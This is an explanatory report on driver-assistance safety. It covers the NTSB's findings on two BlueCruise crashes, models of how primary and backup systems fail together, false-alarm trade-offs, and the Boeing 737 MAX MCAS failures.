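The San Antonio driver's three short glances each restarted the count. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is slightly too high, because most of the look that triggered the first alert happened before the 30 seconds began. Counting only what the records place inside that period gives 10 to 13 seconds, which is at least a third of it.

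Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The car must alert the driver after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Under those rules the San Antonio driver would probably have received earlier alerts. It is less clear whether they would have saved anyone, because the alert 8 seconds before impact came while the Honda was in plain view, and within three seconds the driver was looking mostly at the screen again.

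In Philadelphia, the camera photographed the driver two seconds before impact, sitting upright with her eyes open and holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later had another driver sit in the same position in a parked Mach-E and look at a phone. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the software classified his gaze as on the windshield, because his eyes were pointing roughly toward it and the camera couldn't detect the phone.

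This was one person in one car, which is enough to show that the gap exists, but it doesn't prove that the Philadelphia driver was reading her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and neither the NTSB nor the police could examine what else she might have been doing on her phone.

The monitoring system couldn't detect that she was drunk, either, because Ford designed it to detect only distraction. A separate feature detects drowsiness and lack of alertness by measuring irregularities in the driver's steering. It can't work while BlueCruise is steering, so turning BlueCruise on removes one way of detecting an impaired driver.

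### Why AEB didn't brake

Two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the car's combined radar and camera data showed only a moving vehicle, 71 metres ahead and off to the right. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The Elantra appeared in the data 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, where AEB required a 5.

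The camera never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar alone. Radar is good at measuring moving objects but also picks up bridges and other fixed structures, so carmakers are reluctant to let it trigger emergency braking without support from the camera. Braking would have made little difference by then, because even at full force from 15 metres away, the car would still have hit the Elantra at more than 60 mph. The collision warning came even later, and the records don't show whether the driver heard it.

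Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect any current system based on radar and a camera to react reliably to a stationary car at night and at such speeds. Its manual, however, describes AEB as working up to the car's top speed, with a caution that darkness may reduce performance. The Mach-E had done well in safety organisations' AEB tests with a stationary car, but those tests went no faster than 25 mph in the United States and 50 mph in Europe. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the Fords' AEB could handle.

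AEB was therefore least able to help in the situation that the cruise control did not respond to, and for much the same reason. The designers wanted both systems to avoid braking for things that weren't there.

### The drivers who got past

In both cases, a driver ahead of the Ford avoided hitting any stopped vehicle. In San Antonio, the driver of a Chevrolet Cruze, a car without even basic cruise control, changed lanes in time, although she remembered seeing no lights on the Honda. In Philadelphia, the driver of the Genesis avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road.

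The Cruze is evidence that a driver who was watching the road could see the Honda soon enough to steer around it. This doesn't show that humans avoid stopped cars more reliably than automation does, because any car that reached the Honda before the crash must have got past it. Two drivers are also too few to show how often people driving manually hit stopped cars at night.

The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra from the Ford until the last few seconds, which would have made the crash harder to avoid for both the driver and the sensors. The NTSB couldn't establish when the Genesis had moved over because the Ford's module stored only two seconds of data before the impact.

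### What the NTSB wants changed

The NTSB's most direct recommendation about backup safety systems is that Ford make BlueCruise require automatic emergency braking (AEB). The NTSB argues that letting drivers switch AEB off while using BlueCruise removes a layer of protection when they may be paying less attention than usual.

AEB was on in both crashes, so this change wouldn't have prevented either. It still seems clearly right, because it barely inconveniences the driver, and braking too late to avoid a crash can still make it much less severe. In the NTSB's example, a car doing 74 mph starts braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle, the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph, and hits it at about 39 mph. According to a study of American crash data by Doecke and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from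 about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

The NTSB also wants Ford to reduce speeding with BlueCruise. The system's hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph and its hands-on mode at up to 113 mph. Ford offers cruise control that follows posted speed limits, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set it to exceed the limit by as much as 20 mph.

A strict speed limit is the change most likely to have helped in Philadelphia. If the car had been going 45 mph, the Elantra would have been in view for almost eight seconds instead of five, the cruise control would no longer have automatically ignored it, and the car's speed would have been in the range where AEB had done well in European tests. With the full 20 mph allowance, though, the car could still have been going 65. In San Antonio, a strict limit would have made little difference, because the 70 mph limit is above the speed at which the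 cruise control starts ignoring stationary vehicles.

For driver monitoring, the NTSB asks Ford to:

- warn drivers who keep taking short looks away from the road
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it
- time its alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible

The NTSB asks NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. It also wants the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines asking carmakers to keep safety features such as automatic emergency braking on during partial automation, and to set the automation's top speed according to what the whole system can handle. The NTSB can only recommend these measures.

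The NTSB also wants all new cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer after a reportable crash, which would help show how often driver and emergency brake both fail. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but they can only report the ones they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars automatically send the company much more crash data, so the counts don't show which system is safer.

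### Ford's reply

Ford responded that no quality defects or equipment failures had been found in BlueCruise, according to Collision Repair Mag's *ADAS Oversight*. Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters.

The criticism is mainly about how Ford designed the system, and the first point doesn't answer it. The cruise control didn't respond to the stopped cars and the monitoring system accepted 0.2-second glances because Ford chose those settings. The second point is fair for Philadelphia but doesn't apply to San Antonio. Shepardson also reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

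However, Ford doesn't seem to have been unusually careless. The NTSB praised it for restricting hands-free driving to mapped motorways and for using a camera to monitor drivers, whereas some other carmakers had relied only on sensing force on the steering wheel. IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

### Letting the driver steer a little

Stricter monitoring catches drivers once they have stopped paying attention. Another approach is to leave them some of the driving, so that they are more likely to stay attentive. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy said she often uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids lane centering because she knows she would get distracted.

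A less drastic option is cooperative steering, which is lane centering that allows the driver to make small adjustments. Ford's and Nissan's systems work this way, but Tesla's and General Motors' don't. IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of these four companies' cars who regularly use partial automation. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position and said what they would do.

In one video, the car was about to overtake a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48 percent less likely when the pickup was weaving. They were also 26 to 29 percent more likely to say they would steer away from the pickup. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands.

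Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become reluctant to steer if they have to keep switching the system back on. The results fit that explanation. Most owners believed their system was cooperative even when it wasn't, so the difference probably came from habit and not from what they had read about the car. Each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so this feature is less likely to explain the result.

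But the survey asked about imagined situations, and people may not do what they say they would. The owners had also chosen their cars, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in ways that affect their answers. BlueCruise is a cooperative system, but that didn't help in either crash. The San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting an arm on it.

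## Why might the order of human and machine change how often both fail?

A hazard gets through when the primary misses it and the backstop then misses it too, as in the two BlueCruise crashes. The chance of that is

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backstop fails, given that the primary has failed)

The last term is the backstop's failure rate on hazards the primary has already missed, which can be much higher than its failure rate in general.

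The order of human and machine does not change how often both fail if their errors are independent, meaning that one's failure does not make the other's more likely. Suppose each misses one hazard in 1,000. Together they would both miss one hazard in a million, whichever of them was driving.

Dependent errors alone don't make the order matter either. If fog hides a stopped car from both the driver and the camera, it hides the car whoever is driving. The case for preferring one order therefore has to rest on how the person and the software behave differently in each role. For example, a person may pay less attention when supervising than when driving, and software may respond later as an emergency brake than as the driver.

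### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a driver misses one hazard in 1,000 and AEB catches half of those, roughly in line with the PARTS estimate for rear-end crashes. Out of a million hazards, the driver misses 1,000 and AEB misses 500 of those.

Suppose the software drives and also misses one hazard in 1,000, while a human supervises. If the human is attentive and catches 90 percent of those misses, 100 hazards per million get through. That is a fifth as many as with a human driver and AEB, which brakes only at the last moment.

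After hours of uneventful watching, the supervisor will probably catch far fewer. Suppose the figure is 10 percent when the supervisor's mind is elsewhere:

| Share of the time the supervisor is attentive | Share of the software's misses caught | Hazards per million that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100 |
| 75% | 70% | 300 |
| 50% | 50% | 500 |
| 25% | 30% | 700 |
| 0% | 10% | 900 |

Software supervised by a human does better than a human driver with automatic emergency braking (AEB) if the supervisor is attentive more than half the time, and worse if the supervisor is attentive less often.

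The flip point also depends on how well the software drives. If it missed one hazard in 500, the supervisor would have to catch 75 percent of its misses to match the human with AEB, which means being attentive about 81 percent of the time. If it missed one in 2,000, it would match the human with AEB even with the supervisor asleep. So the argument for putting the human first is strong only while the software is not much better at driving than the human. (A later section deals with software that is.)

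Every figure in the table is far above the one in a million that independent errors would give. There are several reasons to expect this in practice, and only some favour one order over the other.

### Supervisors relax when the primary is good

People check less carefully when they expect to find nothing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) compared two groups of students, 42 in all, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot had already inspected the boards, and saw the defects marked. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked.

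People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people checking after the robot found 3.3. The share they missed therefore rose from about 15 percent to 34 percent.

The images were blurred except under a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the team could measure how much of each board they looked at. The two groups uncovered about the same area and took about the same time. The people checking after the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them. If supervising drivers do this too, a camera that tracks their eyes won't detect it.

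This is weak evidence about driving because the experiment was small, the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and inspecting circuit boards is a very different task. The robot was also very useful. People working alone missed 19 of the 96 defects. If the second group left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and human together missed fewer than two.

Other research suggests that a backup checks less carefully when the primary is highly reliable. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which two people checked a document one after the other. The second person spent less time and missed more errors than someone working alone, but only when the first was highly reliable. In another study, two people monitoring the same automated chemical plant together cross-checked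 it no more than one person did alone.

Cymek's own experiments used a search task modelled on reading mammograms. There was no sign of reduced effort when the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks. When the marks were visible, the second inspector searched for significantly less time than the first but found about as many targets. Pairs outperformed individuals in both experiments. A supervising driver is like the inspector who can see the marks, because the driver constantly sees and feels what the software is doing.

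Interviews with Tesla owners in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* partly fit this pattern. FSD Beta users reported more stress and a higher workload because the system was unfinished and disengaged often. With Autopilot, they found it easier to relax and do other small things. But many also said Autopilot made them more attentive to the car and its surroundings.

If supervisors do relax as software improves, they could cancel out some or all of the improvement. Suppose the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and the supervisor catches 70 percent of the hazards it misses. Of every million hazards, 300 get past both. If the software improves to missing one in 2,000 but the supervisor then catches only 40 percent of those, 300 per million still get past both.

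The main reason to expect the order to matter is that automatic emergency braking (AEB) runs the same checks whether the driver is excellent or drunk. But software is also less effective as a backup, because it can't slow the car early. The human-first design is better only if humans lose more effectiveness than software does when they are the backup.

### When the extra backstop uses the same sensors

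The worked example was unfair to partial automation because it left out the emergency brake that partially automated cars usually also have.

If AEB still stopped half of the hazards that reached it, partial automation would leave 500 hazards per million unstopped even if the supervisor caught none. A human driver with AEB leaves the same number, so partial automation would be safer if the supervisor caught any.

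But AEB is unlikely to do that well, because, as Cicchino notes, its sensors are similar to those of partial automation. If the driving software misses a stopped car because the radar signal is ambiguous, AEB will probably have the same difficulty, as with BlueCruise. AEB has a good chance of detecting a car that a human driver misses because of a phone, since the phone doesn't affect the radar.

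Suppose AEB stops only 10 percent of the hazards that both the driving software and the supervisor have missed. The supervisor then has to catch at least 44 percent of the software's misses for partial automation to match the human-first design, only slightly less than the 50 percent needed without AEB. The same emergency brake helps much more behind a human driver than behind software that uses the same sensors as the brake.

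Sensors that work on different physical principles can reduce this problem, but they don't remove it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that different sensors don't ensure that the software processing their signals will fail independently. Two teams of engineers can make the same mistake about what the signals mean.

### Some hazards are hard for everyone

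Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote on the output. This method depends on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

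Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times in the million tests if their errors had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often.

Program 20 was right 99.9 percent of the time, but as a backstop to program 8 it would have caught none of its errors. Program 8 failed 323 tests, and program 20 failed all of those among its own 936 failures. The two programs came from different universities, and if their errors had been independent, they would probably never have failed the same test.

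In the opposite order, program 8 would have caught 613 of program 20's 936 failures, or 65 percent. Both programs would still have failed on the same 323 tests, despite the much higher catch rate. So a backstop's catch rate is a poor guide to which order is safer unless the primary's failure rate is also known.

This pair is an extreme case, and many other pairs never failed together. But about half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees.

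The experiment used students and fairly short programs, so the factor of ten may not carry over to other software, let alone to drivers. Redundancy still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived now that language models make extra versions cheap, and raises the question of whether AI models also make the same mistakes as each other.

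A model by Eckhardt and Lee, which Littlewood and colleagues explain, shows why separately written programs fail together. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of a case x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs written separately both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the cases X that might come up gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

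E is the average, and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case. The first term on the right is how often both would fail if their errors were independent. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is higher unless every case is equally hard.

The effect can be very large. Suppose 999 hazards in 1,000 are easy, and each party misses one in 2,000 of those. The remaining hazard is hard, and each party misses it half the time. Each party then misses about one hazard in 1,000 overall, as in the worked example. But both miss about 250 in a million, almost all of them hard, instead of the one in a million expected if their misses were independent. The backstop is more likely to miss a hazard that the primary has missed, because about half of those hazards are hard, compared with one in 1,000 of all hazards.

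A human and a car's software are less alike than two programs, which should help. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. If A and B each have their own difficulty function, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same hazards tend to be hard for both parties, and negative if hazards that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both parties fail on the same hazard less often than they would if their errors were independent.

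Human drivers and software have some complementary weaknesses. Drowsiness doesn't affect radar, and a stationary car that software filters out can be obvious to someone watching the road. But both do worse in some of the same conditions, such as darkness and bad weather, in which PARTS found AEB less effective. It's hard to say whether the complementary or the shared weaknesses matter more. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system.

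The covariance is the same whichever party is A, so the order still makes no difference in this model. The order matters only if the human's difficulty function differs between driving and supervising. The experiments on checking suggest that it does, but they don't measure how large the difference is on the road.

Testing can't easily settle whether human and machine fail independently, because joint failures are so rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to show, with 99 percent confidence, that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. Showing a rate of one in a million by the same method would take about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence in extremely reliable systems. Multiplying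 two small failure rates to get a tiny one assumes that the failures are independent, which is probably false and very hard to check.

### Why a rare hazard demands a very low false-alarm rate

The comparison so far covers only missed hazards. A backup that can intervene will sometimes do so when it shouldn't, and real emergencies are so rare that even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the times it intervenes.

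Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car passes ten things per mile that software could mistake for a threat, such as parked cars, signs and bridges. The driver needs rescuing once every 100,000 miles. One in a million of these objects is therefore a real emergency. The share of interventions that are justified is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (one in a million), d is the share of real emergencies in which the software brakes, and f is the share of harmless objects for which it brakes. Let d be one half, and suppose that every justified intervention prevents a crash and 2 percent of false interventions cause one. Over 100,000 miles, the software prevents an average of 0.5 crashes, and the rest depends on f:

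| False-alarm rate (f) | False interventions | Share of interventions that are justified | Crashes caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 33% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 83% | 0.002 |

The system in the top row responds correctly to 99.99 percent of harmless objects but causes four crashes for every one it prevents. Its false-alarm rate has to be below about one in 40,000 for it to prevent more crashes than it causes. For most of its braking to be correct, the rate has to be below one in two million.

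Fatal crashes are rarer still. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an NHTSA estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025, or one every 91 million miles. At ten objects per mile, even a system with the false-alarm rate in the bottom row would brake needlessly about 90 times for each death.

A stricter threshold for braking lowers the false-alarm rate but makes the system miss more real hazards, which is probably part of why AEB prevents only about half of rear-end crashes.

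False interventions are mostly a problem for the human-first design. When a supervising driver steps in needlessly, usually the only result is that they drive for a while. But partial automation doesn't avoid the problem completely, because software that is driving can also brake for something that isn't there.

### Do drivers get careless behind AEB?

Drivers may pay less attention when they have good automatic emergency braking, just as supervisors may when they have good driving software. If they do, the case for putting the human first is weaker, because the human becomes less attentive in both designs.

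Economists call this the offset hypothesis, and Peltzman applied it to car safety rules in 1975. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most tests since then have found some offsetting behaviour but relied on aggregate data. Psychologists use the broader term behavioural adaptation, which includes changes for the better.

In the worked example, drivers would have to miss twice as many hazards to cancel out the benefit of AEB, but a smaller increase could still change which design is better. If drivers with AEB missed 50 percent more hazards and AEB still stopped half, 750 per million would get through. Partial automation would then be better if the supervisor was attentive more than about a fifth of the time. This comparison leaves out any AEB behind the supervisor.

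Some drivers seem to rely on AEB in this way. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers. One said her husband drove at 120 km/h on rural roads with a limit of 100, knowing that the collision alarm and automatic braking would respond. Drivers may also rely on AEB in other people's cars. *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2020) found that drivers did less to protect themselves when they believed an approaching car had it.

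Studies of collision warnings, which usually come with AEB, have found mixed effects on driving. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite one in which drivers left smaller safety margins with a warning system that adapted to the driver. But one of their interviewees kept further back from the car ahead to avoid setting off the warning. In the simulator study *Behavioural adaptation and effectiveness of a Forward Collision Warning System*, drivers' behaviour improved when they got the warning and was no worse after they lost it. In *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors*, drivers with a warning system matched the speed changes of the car ahead less closely, possibly because they were leaving extra room.

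Unlike interviews and short simulator sessions, crash data can show how much any of this matters on the road, because they include the effects of whatever drivers do in response to the technology. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and the police-reported crashes those cars were in. They compared versions of the same model that gained driver assistance in different years, so that differences between the buyers of different models wouldn't distort the result. Cars with driver assistance had 11 to 14 percent fewer crashes of all kinds.

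The PARTS figure for AEB also reflects drivers' real behaviour, but only in rear-end crashes. If people who trusted their emergency brake also ran more red lights, the PARTS figure would leave out the resulting crashes. The Texas study covers every type of crash, so it would include them, and it still found a clear reduction.

The study is less conclusive about AEB alone, because the cars' packages could also include adaptive cruise control and lane departure warnings. The estimated change in fatal multi-vehicle crashes was close to zero, with an interval from 22 percent fewer to 28 percent more. The data also end in 2018, when few drivers had used these systems for long.

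The studies show that carelessness hasn't cancelled out the benefit of AEB, but neither shows that drivers are just as careful with it. If drivers missed 25 percent more hazards with AEB, but it prevented a crash in 60 percent of the cases they missed, crashes would still fall by half. The "half" in the worked example came from real crashes, so it already allows for any carelessness in rear-end crashes.

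Drivers have good reasons to relax less when AEB is backing them up than when they are supervising automation. With AEB, they still have to steer and control the speed, and it acts so rarely that they get little practice in relying on it. Someone supervising partial automation can spend hours watching it work without a problem. In the Australian interviews, the drivers who described zoning out were mostly talking about cruise control, ordinary or adaptive. One had stopped at a red light with adaptive cruise control on and couldn't remember how they had stopped.

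## When does an automatic override become a hazard?

Software that can brake or steer without the driver's permission can also do so when nothing is wrong. With emergency braking, a false intervention is usually over in a second or two. In aviation, repeated false interventions brought down two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Because of a false sensor reading, software on each plane pushed the nose down again and again while the pilots tried to raise it. All 346 people on board the two planes died.

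### What the software was for

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to FAA (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in a few unusual situations, such as an approaching stall. An aircraft stalls, losing lift, when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. When a sensor near the nose measured a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

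MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The FAA describes it as a way of giving the control column the right feel, not as an emergency system. But it was built like a backup to the pilot, since the software intervened when the aircraft seemed to be nearing the edge of its safety envelope.

A pilot can raise the nose in two ways. Pulling the column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. Thumb switches move the whole stabiliser, which is called trimming. The stabiliser is more powerful than the elevators, so if it tilts far enough nose-down, pulling the column can't hold the nose up.

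### How a small correction grew

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how MCAS became more powerful during development. At first it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in manoeuvres that airline passengers rarely experience. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act there too. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because control surfaces have less effect at low speed.

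The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Whenever a pilot used the trim switches and let go, MCAS reset. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved. The Seattle Times concluded that this repetition gave MCAS effectively unlimited power.

Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. These sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. According to the House committee, CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

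Boeing's engineers noticed both weaknesses. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had countered a test pilot's attempts to trim, another asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but conceded that a pilot struggling against MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Participants in a review meeting decided that faulty sensor readings didn't require a redesign.

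Airline pilots didn't know MCAS existed. In 2013, Boeing employees had agreed to present it as an addition to an older trim function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed, not knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

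Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar fitted a replacement left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders. In local time:

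- 6:20 a.m. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes.
- 6:21. The captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer didn't respond. The first officer told the controller that they had a flight control problem.
- 6:22. The pilots retracted the flaps, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain trimmed against the movement and had the flaps extended again.
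- 6:23 to 6:24. With the flaps out, the aircraft climbed to about 5,000 feet. The first officer looked for the airspeed checklist and couldn't find it.
- 6:25. The flaps retracted again, with no discussion on the voice recording. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up.
- 6:25 to 6:30. MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, and each time the captain trimmed back. The first officer was reading the checklist and answering the controller, who kept giving them new headings.
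- 6:30:48. The captain asked the first officer to take over, but didn't mention the constant trimming.

The trim scale runs down to 0, which is fully nose-down, and level flight is at about 4.7. The captain had kept the aircraft under control by holding the setting above 5. This is what happened in the last minute:

| MCAS activation | Nose-down movement | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim setting | Pull on the column |
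|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | Not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 6:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None | | |

The recorded times add up to about two minutes of nose-up trim by the captain and 96 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS. The first officer trimmed nose-up for only 10 seconds, while MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23. He mostly pulled on the column instead, with a force that reached 103 pounds, and by then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The certification rules that the KNKT quotes allow test manoeuvres to require at most 75 pounds with two hands, and only briefly.

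The KNKT notes that the first officer's training records showed repeated difficulty handling the aircraft and that the two pilots communicated poorly. Both were probably factors. But the captain had kept the aircraft level only by repeating the same correction about every 15 seconds, and it was safe only as long as someone continued.

### Pilots as the backup to the backup

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a rating not severe enough to require a second sensor. Boeing based that rating on the assumption that pilots would feel the column grow heavy or see the trim wheel turning, recognise the known fault of a runaway stabiliser, and follow the procedure for it. That procedure includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would do this within about four seconds.

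The pilots therefore had to back up a system that was itself a backup, with only seconds to act. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot reacted in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this. It also cited the NTSB's finding that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a failed sensor sets off. On the real flights, the pilots had to identify the trim problem while the control column shook and several speed and altitude warnings went off.

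Three airline crews faced the fault:

- The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the crash used the cutout switches and landed safely. They had discussed the aircraft's problems with the engineer before take-off. Afterwards they didn't report the shaking column or their use of the switches, so the next crew had no warning of either.
- The crew of Lion Air 610 never identified a runaway stabiliser.
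- The crew of Ethiopian 302 used the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS took over, according to The Seattle Times, and still crashed.

The Ethiopian crash is the stronger evidence that the design required too much of pilots. The NTSB says that Boeing had sent all MAX operators information about MCAS four months earlier, so a lack of documentation can't fully explain the crash. The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' own trim switches. The pilots then had only a hand-turned wheel to adjust the trim, and it is very hard to turn at high speed when the stabiliser is far out of position. The crew later restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

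### What Boeing had to repair

The FAA required changes that correspond closely to the flaws. The last column is an inference from the Lion Air data.

| Flaw | Repair | Probable effect on Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | The sensors differed by 21 degrees from the take-off roll onwards, so MCAS would not have acted |
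| MCAS reset each time a pilot trimmed, then acted again | One activation per event, and trimming no longer resets it | One nose-down movement instead of more than 20 |
| Repeated movements could overpower the elevators | MCAS stops while the elevators can still control the aircraft | The first officer could have held the nose up by pulling on the column |

Boeing says pilots can override the new limit with the control column. Any one of these three repairs would probably have saved the aircraft, and Boeing made them all. If both sensors gave the same false reading, the other two limits would still leave the pilots in control.

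When the two sensors disagree, the software can't determine which one is wrong, so it switches MCAS off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out that this is acceptable because the pilots can fly without it. An automatic backup can generally switch itself off like this if the human in control is competent. This is an advantage of putting the human first, because software that is driving can't simply stop when its sensors disagree.

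The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. A wider review had found another, extremely unlikely computer fault that pilots would have to respond to quickly, so Boeing added a monitor that shuts down erroneous trim commands. Boeing also fixed a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors, which had worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. Pilots received new training and eight new or revised procedures.

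### Phantom braking

Drivers call any sudden braking with no apparent cause "phantom braking", but the term covers two different failures. When a human is driving and automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates needlessly, the backup has intervened by mistake. When adaptive cruise control or partial automation brakes needlessly, the software is the primary driver and has driven badly, and the human has to correct it.

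NHTSA has investigated both kinds:

- Nissan, from September 2019. The investigation covered about 550,000 Rogues from model years 2017 and 2018. Owners reported that AEB activated at places such as railway crossings and bridges. The reports included 14 crashes and five injuries.
- Honda, from February 2022. NHTSA began with 278 complaints about AEB in 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. In April 2024 it widened the investigation to about 3 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had reports of 47 crashes and more than 90 injuries.
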